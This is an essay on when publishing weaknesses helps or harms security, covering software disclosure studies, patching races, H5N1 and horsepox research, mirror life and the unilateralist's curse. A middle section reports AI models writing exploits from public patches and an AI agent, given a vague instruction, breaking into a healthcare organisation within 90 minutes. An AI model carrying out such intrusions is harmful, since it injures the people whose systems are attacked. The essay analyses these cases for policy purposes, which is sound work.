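Publishing a weakness informs both the people who want to exploit it and the people who want to fix it. Whether disclosure makes anyone safer depends on what each side can do with the information and how quickly.

Computer security experts say that there is no "security through obscurity", but according to a Second World War slogan, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right (Swire, 2004).

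### Swire's model

Swire considered how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders separately. He rated each effect as high or low, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Publish. Example: open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. | Publication hardly matters. Example: facts that everyone already knows. |
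| **Helps attackers a lot** | Tell selected people. Example: warning banks about a new kind of fraud. | Keep it secret. Example: the location of a minefield. |

Both slogans are therefore right about the cases their users had in mind. The table alone doesn't settle disputes, because people who disagree about a disclosure usually disagree about which cell it belongs in. Swire's explanation of why secrecy works worse for computers is more useful.

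In Swire's model, secrecy protects a defence less if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It protects more if defenders can change the defence between attempts. For example, a village might defend itself with a pit covered in leaves. If the first raider falls in but escapes and tells the others, the villagers will need a new pit to catch the second.

An attacker may get only one try at a guarded building, but can buy a copy of a popular program and test it at home all year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden weakness, one attempt will probably fail, but 500 attempts have about a 99% chance of success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) noted that spying on people is an exception. Secrecy helps an eavesdropper a great deal because people who don't know that someone is listening learn nothing about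 the surveillance from each call.

Swire concluded that computer security and physical security do not differ in principle. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, called this simply wrong. He argued that people notice when somebody steals a chair, but may not notice when somebody breaks into their computer. This is a good point, but it fits Swire's model quite well. Defenders who haven't noticed an attack won't change anything before the next one, while the attacker has learned that his method works.

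### Why software is an easy case

Shevlane and Dafoe added that defenders who understand a danger may still have no fix for it, or no affordable way to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Together with Swire's points, this gives four things to check.

| Question | Favours disclosure | Favours secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | A small change removes the weakness. | The weakness is part of how the system works. |
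| How fast does the fix spread? | One company can update everyone. | Millions of people have to replace or relearn something. |
| What do attackers already know? | They have the information or will soon find it. | They would probably never find it. |
| Can they repeat the attack? | Early victims can warn everyone else. | The first success does most of the damage. |

Most of these factors favor disclosing an ordinary software flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install patches automatically. Software flaws are also easier to find than most scientific results, so attackers might well find the same flaw themselves.

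Disclosing a flaw helps defenders much less with locks than with software. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He saw no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locks can't be replaced over the internet. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, although he was following the normal practice of his own field.

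Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false text. Two Brown University students soon built their own version, partly to show that delay was futile. One of them criticised OpenAI's wait of several months as longer than is common for software flaws.

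Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and they can't easily stop. Software that detects AI output may not help much either. The developers of Grover, a fake news generator, found that after their detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

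That conclusion rests on reasoning and examples, not measurements of misuse. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, but GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards. Some social weaknesses also have easy partial fixes. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they send money, though teaching every pensioner to do the same is much harder. The target of the attack matters more than whether the research concerns AI. For example, an AI method for finding software flaws is dangerous, but programmers can patch the flaws it finds.

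### How companies and attackers respond

Studies of software from the 2000s show that disclosure speeds up both attackers and defenders. In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies patched secret and public flaws. At any given time, a company without a patch was about two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Arora and colleagues estimated that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by 35 days, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of security fixes in open-source projects.

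In an earlier paper, from 2006, Arora and two colleagues counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers put online to see who attacks them. On average, secret flaws attracted fewer attacks than flaws that were public and patched. When a company patched a flaw nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. A patch discloses a flaw because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

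Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had reported through restricted channels. In their 2015 paper, they found that immediate publication made attacks happen sooner and spread them to more of the potential targets, but didn't change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at around the same time, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. In a 2012 study, Ransbotham, Mitra and Jon Ramsey found fewer attempted attacks on flaws that finders had sold to companies that then report them privately to the software maker.

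Disclosing a flaw can speed up the patch, but it can also make attacks more frequent. Suppose a company would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw, and disclosure cuts this to 25. If damage is proportional to the number of attacks before the patch, disclosure reduces it only if attacks become less than 60/25 = 2.4 times as frequent. If they become ten times as frequent, users would have been better off waiting. Coordinated disclosure tries to speed up the patch by threatening publication, without exposing users in the meantime.

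None of these studies was an experiment. People who find flaws may be more likely to publish some kinds immediately, such as those that are easy to exploit, which could explain part of the difference in attacks. The data also come from a time when far fewer programs updated themselves.

### The patching race

A patch protects only the people who install it. Suppose that *t* days after a company releases a patch, the share of computers still without it is

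exp(−*t*/30).

Half the computers then have the patch after about three weeks. If attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an exploit, they find exp(−20/30) = 51% of computers unprotected. If they need one day, they find 97% unprotected.

The faster attackers have nearly twice as many targets, but they would gain very little by speeding up further. If they built an exploit in one hour instead of one day, 99.9% of computers would be unprotected instead of 97%. Defenders have much more room to improve. If the average computer received the patch after six hours, only about 2% would still be unprotected against a one-day exploit. Once attackers can build exploits within a day, the share of computers left unprotected depends almost entirely on how fast people install patches.

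The curve underestimates how long slow organisations take to patch their machines. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI's effects on software security, cite evidence that half of vulnerable computers received a patch within 27 days if updates were silent and 41 days if users installed them by hand. Those figures are close enough to the assumed three weeks. But they also cite evidence that patches for some office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines, while the formula predicts 69 days. The last machines to be patched may be forgotten old servers or hospital equipment that staff are afraid to restart.

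### How soon attacks come

Several organisations have measured the time from disclosure to attack, and their results look contradictory. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the security company Mandiant measured a mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025, so on average attacks began before there was a patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European product rules, uses data from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks how soon the first exploit appears. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, and Lbath and colleagues use the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

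| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 (estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock | Median time from disclosure to first trusted exploit | 771 days in 2018, 0 in 2025–2026 |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA listing | 8.5 days, falling to 5.0 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from public record to CISA listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

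Part of the disagreement is arithmetical, because a few long secret campaigns can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. The Zero Day Clock's fall is probably exaggerated too, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can't yet have had its first exploit 771 days later, whereas one from 2018 could. An exploit also isn't necessarily an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that many flaws with public exploit code never feature in attacks, and that many attackers use unpublished code.

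Data on when flaws were attacked and patched are also poor. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 3,756 exploited flaws with an attack date and found a patch date for only 590 of them. For 2,401 of the 3,756, the attack date was the day the flaw entered a catalogue, which could be long after the first attack.

Attacks seem to come sooner than they did in 2018. However, *Certifying Ghosts* dates most of this change to between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could do much hacking. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change since then.

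Attacks that begin before disclosure are also a reason to publish. If attackers already know about a flaw, disclosing it can help defenders a lot without teaching those attackers anything, though other attackers may still learn from it. A disclosure can't cause an attack that came before it, although a negative average time from disclosure to attack is often presented as evidence that disclosure has become more dangerous.

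### Attackers with AI

In demonstrations, AI already builds exploits as fast as the one-day attackers in the calculation. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for the core software of web browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out.

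Real attackers were slower to change. On November 3, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen a surge in flaws found and fixed, but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

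The attackers were using hacking frameworks, software that lets an AI agent work through an attack with little supervision. Companies had designed the frameworks to test their own defences, but the attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn instantly from failure (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In one attack, someone told a model in very general terms to break into an Argentine healthcare organisation, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

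The NCSC also stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. Its staff thought that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, and that the frameworks were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, at least for now. These attacks are therefore weak evidence against disclosing new flaws. The victims had usually left an old weakness open, and AI made those victims easier to find. But many forgotten servers had been safe because nobody bothered to search for them by hand, so AI can make an old publication more dangerous years later.

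Lbath and colleagues' finding that attacks aren't coming any sooner doesn't contradict the NCSC. Their 2026 figures on listed attacks cover only flaws published by mid-July, before the rise began, and attacks on old flaws wouldn't make attacks on new ones come sooner. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable.

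### Do the old disclosure rules still fit?

The usual 90-day wait before disclosure made sense when flaws were hard to find and attackers needed time to study a patch. AI has weakened both assumptions, which strengthens the case for a shorter deadline, but companies may not be able to meet one. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them, gives companies 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At that pace, a 30-day deadline would make most such flaws public before companies had fixed them.

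Some companies can go faster. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to handle reports that credited an AI system. A single deadline probably won't work well for both browsers and industrial equipment, because a browser maker can update its users overnight, while a factory may have to stop production to install an update.

AI also weakens the case for the common practice of waiting to publish a flaw's details after it is patched. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has usually waited until 30 days after the patch if the software's maker fixed the flaw on time. On the earlier curve, 37% of computers are still unprotected at that point. The wait made sense when few attackers could work out the flaw from the patch. If an AI model can do that in hours, attackers no longer need the published details, but defenders still need them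 to check whether they have already been attacked.

The number of reports may be a bigger problem than their timing. Public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws sent to them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of carefully selected ones, though the programmes also differed in other ways. A volunteer who receives 300 reports can't fix them all by a deadline, so publication would mostly help attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods is consistent with this. Lbath and colleagues advise finders who use AI to send only confirmed flaws, each with a proposed fix.

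*Certifying Ghosts* argues that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same weakness as the 90-day rule, because it assumes manufacturers can update their products before attackers exploit a flaw. Its evidence is the Zero Day Clock's median of zero, which covers only exploited flaws. Most flaws are never exploited, and updates still protect against those that attackers exploit later. The rule may therefore work better than the paper implies, though it offers little protection against the most dangerous flaws.

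The best answer to faster exploits is faster patching, and by December the NCSC was telling organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But patching within hours is risky because it leaves little time to test. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI seems to have contributed to recent outages in the United States.

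### The H5N1 papers

The 2011 bird flu experiments raised the same questions in a field where nobody can send out a patch. H5N1 rarely spreads between people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, which is a fatality rate of 53%, though they give it as 58%. The true rate is probably lower, since mild infections often go unrecorded. But the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5%.

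The two papers came from Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board expected the government to send the details privately to people who needed them, such as laboratories monitoring wild viruses.

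Officials struggled to find a workable and legal way to share the details privately. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu researchers favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and might help surveillance. Fouchier had also made clear that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, contrary to what many people had thought. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

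Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Whether or not he was right, the board's options had changed along with its information. In December members could support limited sharing, but by March they were choosing between full publication and something close to suppression. Some who voted to publish may still have preferred limited sharing. Even with the same papers and briefings, a third of the board disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper.

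### Did surveillance use the findings?

Researchers did use the findings, though it is hard to show that this made anyone safer. In the same issue of *Science* as Fouchier's paper, Colin Russell and colleagues searched the known genetic sequences of wild viruses and found that some viruses already had part of the combination of mutations. The CDC also compiled an inventory of worrying genetic changes in H5N1 for laboratories around the world. When another bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in China in 2013, researchers quickly noticed that it carried a change the two experiments had highlighted.

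H7N9 killed hundreds but never spread easily between people. The match gave researchers a reason to worry, but they couldn't use it to predict what the virus would do. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that such experiments were of limited use for surveillance, because the same change can have different effects in different viruses and because laboratories sample too few animals too slowly. Scientists already knew about some of the changes before 2011, so later warnings were only partly due to the two papers.

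There is no well-documented case of officials preventing an outbreak because of a match with these papers, and no known case of anyone misusing them. Both facts are weak evidence about whether the board was right, since avoided and deliberate pandemics would be rare even if the papers made them somewhat more likely.

### Why biology is harder

Once a programmer knows what is wrong, most of the work of fixing it is often done, but a vaccine maker who knows how a virus could change still has most of the work left to do. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The American public could not get it until December, because the company first had to test it and build up production. During the 2009 flu pandemic, most of the vaccine in the United States arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

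Suppose a new infection starts with one person and the number of new cases doubles every week. If a vaccine takes 26 weeks, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, new cases in the week it arrives. Halving the wait to 13 weeks would reduce this to about 8,000. Speed therefore matters even more than it does for software. AI may help researchers design a vaccine faster, but it can save only some of the time because people still have to take part in trials, fill vials and give injections.

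Defenders against a pandemic also have less chance to learn from repeated attacks. When criminals attack a thousand companies with the same method, the first few victims can warn the rest. A contagious virus needs only one successful release and then spreads by itself, so in Swire's terms a secret that stops the first attempt is much more valuable. Attackers can test a computer program privately but not a human pandemic, so they may learn more from a researcher's published experiment than from their own efforts.

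Some cases in biology resemble software. The antitoxin for botulinum toxin H was already in storage, so disclosure would have harmed defenders very little. If governments had a tested vaccine that worked against a wide range of H5N1 viruses, and enough doses for everyone, publishing a new way for the virus to spread would be much less dangerous. Without such a vaccine, defenders who read the paper on the same day as an attacker would still need most of a year to protect people.

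## How to weigh a case, and who should decide

Two people who agree about almost everything else can disagree about publishing a dangerous idea. One may think a few terrorist groups would gain a great deal from it, while the other thinks defenders could quickly make it useless. A calculation can show which belief the answer depends on, but it won't end their dispute.

### Adding up the harm

For each type of attacker, multiply the number of attackers (*n*) by the rise in each one's chance of attacking successfully (Δ*p*) and by the deaths per successful attack (*h*). The total over all types is the harm that publication adds:

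*D* = sum of (*n* × Δ*p* × *h*).

The expected harm without publication, *H*, uses each attacker's original chance in place of the rise. These figures are invented:

| Attackers | Number | Chance without publication | Chance with publication | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths without publication | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
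| Groups | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| States | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 500 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **602** | **54** |

Suppose that defenders who read the publication can prevent a share *d* of all these deaths. The expected total is then (*H* + *D*) × (1 − *d*), which is lower than *H* only if

*d* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

In the example, the break-even share is 54/656, or about 8%. If defenders can prevent more than that, publication saves lives on balance.

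Publication triples a lone attacker's chance of success and raises a group's by only half, but groups account for 50 of the 54 added deaths because each starts with a much better chance and can kill more people. Someone who heard only about the tripling would therefore worry about lone attackers instead of groups.

The states gain nothing from the publication, but they affect the result because they cause most of the deaths that a defence might prevent. If a state could easily get around the defence, defenders would have to prevent 54 of the 156 deaths expected from everyone else, or about 35%. Two people who accept every number in the table could therefore still disagree about whether to publish.

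The break-even share also rises as *H* falls. If no attacker would have used the method without the publication, *H* is zero, and defenders would have to prevent all the added deaths to break even. This is a strong reason not to publish a new method of attack that nobody else is likely to think of.

### Guesses and the value of waiting

If publication raised each group's chance by five percentage points instead of half a point, *D* would be 504 and the break-even share about 46%. With only ten groups, most of which never attack, nobody could tell from experience whether the increase was half a point or five. The best evidence is about beginners, the attackers who matter least here, because researchers can recruit them for a trial but can't recruit terrorist groups.

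Someone who is unsure between the two figures should weight each by its probability rather than use only the likelier one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the rise is small and a 20% chance that it is large. The average added harm is 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 504 = 144 deaths, which puts the break-even share at about 19%. The 20% chance of a large rise more than doubles what defenders must achieve, which supports the advice of Lewis and colleagues to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

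Nobody can undo a publication, so the researcher should also ask whether she could learn more before deciding. Suppose defenders could prevent 15% of the deaths. Publishing would then save about 44 lives if the rise is small and lead to about 338 more deaths if it is large, an average loss of about 32 lives. If an expert on terrorist groups could tell her whether the rise is small or large, she would publish only if it is small, for an average gain of about 36 lives. If the deaths would fall evenly over ten years and the expert needs six months, the delay would reduce that gain by a twentieth, to about 34 lives.

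Waiting is much less attractive if the expert can't really tell the two cases apart, or if somebody else is likely to publish first. Asking the expert also means telling one more person.

A publication may have benefits unrelated to defence, such as a better medicine. If these benefits save *B* lives, it is worth publishing when *d*(*H* + *D*) + *B* is greater than *D*. But *B* should include only benefits that depend on publishing. If a company can develop the medicine while keeping the dangerous part private, the medicine is not a reason to release that part, however many lives it saves. Free inquiry also has value, though that value is hard to express in lives.

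Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, rejects this whole approach for biology. She argues that weighing risks against benefits requires certainty, and that scientists, funders and publishers should instead have to prove that their work is not dangerous. The gap between 8% and 46% supports her distrust of the numbers. But people can calculate with uncertain figures, as the researcher did when she averaged two, and a rule that forbids anything not proved safe also harms people. Under such a rule, Arnon's team might have kept the botulinum sequence secret for even longer, since they could not have proved it harmless without the tests that secrecy was delaying. Lentzos's rule makes more sense for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, because there a tenfold error could kill millions of people.

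### Mirror life

The table leaves out careless actors, but for some dangers, such as mirror bacteria, they matter more than attackers do. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins from only one form and their DNA from only one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it, and that it could infect people, animals and plants while the natural predators of bacteria left it alone.

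In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science* and called for broad discussion of what to do (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Another, Esvelt, had warned against careless disclosure six years earlier.

In a technical report published with the paper, the group explained why it had gone public. It accepted that publication would draw attention to the danger, and that this is not always the best way to reduce one. But many academic researchers hoped to create mirror life, and several funders had supported them. If nobody objected, the researchers would probably succeed within decades, and they might make the bacteria more dangerous while trying to do something innocent, such as making them easier to grow. The group saw no way to prevent this without telling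 many scientists about the danger.

The report also argued that attackers would gain little in the near term. Creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take many skilled scientists, a large budget and years of work, much like the Human Genome Project. A malicious group could not do this alone, but it might one day finish what well-meaning scientists had started. If those scientists agreed not to develop certain essential components, and suppliers monitored the key materials, the work could remain too hard for a malicious group. The authors wanted that discussion to begin while the barriers were still high.

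Whether a warning lowers the total risk depends heavily on how likely the well-meaning scientists are to cause a catastrophe by accident. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that without a warning there is a 10% chance that they cause one over the next fifty years and a 0.1% chance that somebody causes one on purpose. The warning cuts the chance of an accident to 2% but raises the chance of a deliberate attack tenfold, to 1%. The total still falls from 10.1% to 3%. If the chance of an accident had been only 1%, and the warning had cut it to 0.2%, the total would have risen slightly, from 1.1% to 1.2%.

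There is good evidence that well-meaning scientists were a danger. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a 2025 exchange of views in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota recalls working excitedly on one part of the effort to create mirror cells. She was not equipped to consider what the cells might do to ecosystems or human health, even though she also worked on biosafety. She turned against the project only after other people showed her the evidence, and she thinks the field was lucky to catch the danger in time. If she could miss it, others could too, and a private warning to a few known laboratories would probably not have reached many of them, including students who had not yet joined the field.

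The main weakness of the case for publishing is that it depends on conditions that may not last. The technical barriers will fall as biology advances, but people will still remember the warning. In the same exchange, a scientist at RAND responds to a proposal by John Evans and colleagues for points at which researchers would stop and deliberate. The scientist argues that governance of mirror life must account for people who want to cause a catastrophe and will ignore the rules. The scientist says such people can't do the basic research themselves, and "the way to stop them is to not do their work for them." The scientist wants a much wider "firebreak" that keeps legitimate research far from a finished organism, even if this means giving up some useful applications.

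A firebreak would be a large sacrifice if mirror bacteria turned out to be less dangerous than the 38 scientists fear. But it is the only part of the plan that would still protect people once the idea is widely known, so the case for publishing the warning depends partly on whether scientists accept one.

Several foundations have since paid for further study of the risk, and scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss it, but governments have done less. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote that few people outside specialist circles had heard of mirror life and that governments had not yet set out a policy. They advise officials to explain the danger openly and accessibly, choose analogies with care, adapt the message to each audience and anticipate misunderstandings. Matthew Nicotra, a member of the RAND team, had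 also signed the original warning.

Nineteen months after that warning, the group had started the discussion it wanted but had not obtained the official safeguards. The lack of public attention suggests that the warning has not alerted many potential attackers, though it would take only one capable group to do harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

A voluntary ban on mirror life works only if every capable laboratory respects it. A laboratory that honestly believes the danger is exaggerated could go ahead even if all the others disagree. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

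Suppose ten people know of the same hazardous finding, which should stay private, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Everyone in this example can be unselfish and unbiased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate of an action's value is its true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the action is harmful by about the size of a typical error, one person would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%. As a group grows, its average estimate usually becomes more accurate, but the action goes ahead if even the most optimistic member approves it, and that member's estimate becomes less accurate.

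Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The person who values an item most wins it, and has probably overestimated its worth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the other participants may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item.

In one real example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly thought a few "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

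The simplest way for people to counter the unilateralist's curse is to talk to the others who could act, compare evidence and see whether that resolves their disagreement. This is difficult when the evidence is hazardous or when nobody knows who else has it, and people may still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

Somebody who can't consult the others can adjust their own judgement instead. They should imagine being the most optimistic person in the group, because their decision changes the outcome only if everyone else would hold back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the adjustment should be in a simple case where the true values of actions vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. With two people, each should act only if the benefit seems larger than about half a typical error. With four, it should seem larger than one typical error. *Rational Unilateralists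 Aren’t So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse doesn't apply to every group of agents. But adjusting properly requires some idea of how many others could act, and the discoverer of a secret often has none.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or one vote removes the bias, even an arbitrary rule such as letting the tallest person decide. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and professional norms, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would turn out. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the risks together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

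It isn't obvious who should vote. The people able to release a finding are easier to identify than everyone it might affect, but they may be unusually enthusiastic about it. If only they vote, the vote excludes anyone who chose not to learn how to do the work because they thought it too dangerous.

### What deference costs

Deferring to a group can also silence a warning that people need to hear. This table gives the chances for ten people who judge independently, under rules that require different numbers of them to agree before anyone publishes.

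| Who must agree to publish | Harmful finding (each has a 10% chance of approving) | Justified warning that most support (70%) | Justified warning that few support (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 65% | almost 100% | 89% |
| Any three | 7% | 99.8% | 32% |
| A majority (six) | 0.01% | 85% | 0.6% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 3% | almost 0% |

Requiring three people to agree prevents most of the mistakes and hardly affects warnings that most experts would support. A majority vote prevents few further mistakes, and it almost always suppresses an unpopular warning. If everyone has a veto, even a warning that most people support will almost certainly stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this as the same curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic person deciding for everyone. They give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

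People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so three reviewers from different fields may catch more errors than ten from the same field.

The best-known objection to deciding by an imagined vote is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They also suggest including outsiders in the imagined vote, since many members of the public would have wanted to see the papers.

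That last suggestion helps Ellsberg's case, but it also makes the principle easier to bend, because someone determined to publish can usually think of some group that would approve. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the opposite bias, in which people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically. Scholars in past centuries were often too deferential, so acting alone more often may have brought them closer to the right balance. Bostrom and colleagues think science has since changed, because researchers now win prizes for being original and first. This is plausible for ordinary research, but less so for biosecurity, where junior people already defer to senior ones about what they may discuss. Telling them to defer more could make that problem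 worse.

The mirror life group handled the unilateralist's curse fairly well. Before publishing, it brought together specialists from many fields, including people whose own research would suffer. However, the signatures can't be counted as a vote on whether to publish, because a scientist who opposed going public would have had little reason to sign.

### Horsepox

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether recreating an extinct relative of smallpox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lewis imagined 100 scientists who each consider in good faith whether to do the work. It stays undone only if all 100 decide against it.

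David Evans's team at the University of Alberta did the work in 2016, with money from Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not make people ill, but the same methods could help someone make smallpox, which officially exists in only two laboratories. Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting that November. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. According to Lentzos, the publisher's committee on dual-use research had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

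Noyce and Evans defended the decision in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They argued that many talented scientists could work out the method from earlier papers without a blueprint, and that everyone else would still find the work very hard because it takes advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attackers.

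Both points may be true, but they leave out the people who matter most, those skilled enough to follow the method but not to devise it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, said the paper contained things "that I wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists, however, thought it was no great technical advance. More people will probably be able to use the paper as genes become cheaper to make. Noyce and Evans themselves report that the cost had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

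The claimed benefits were weaker than they first appeared. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found little scientific support for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case. The CDC already had a natural sample of the virus. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, reports that the CDC would have been willing to share it, while Lentzos writes that the CDC refused to let Evans's team use it commercially. If both are right, the team could have studied the virus without making it, and needed the synthetic version mainly so that a company could sell the result. Even then, Inglesby points out, the team could have tested the vaccine without publishing how they made the virus.

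Noyce and Evans also hope for much larger benefits from better tools for building viruses, namely treatments for cancer and malaria. They note that malaria had killed half a million people in the previous year. That is about 57 people an hour, so ending malaria an hour sooner would outweigh the 54 added deaths in the earlier example. But smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and few people now have immunity. A one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million adds 100 expected deaths, as many as malaria causes in nearly two hours. Nobody knows whether the paper will speed up a malaria treatment by an hour, a year or not at all, so this comparison can't justify publishing the method. It is more useful to ask whether those treatments required the full published method, and the argument that they did is weak.

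Evans had more oversight than the lone scientist in Lewis's example. His university approved the work, the team took legal advice, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the team's request. But laboratory approvals mostly concern accidents and infections, and Inglesby argues that the greatest risk came from the information in the paper. Evans thought that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work. He belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, yet according to Inglesby, the committee learned of the experiment only after it was finished. Lentzos notes that American rules on dangerous research would not have covered the project either, because horsepox was not on their list and the funding was private.

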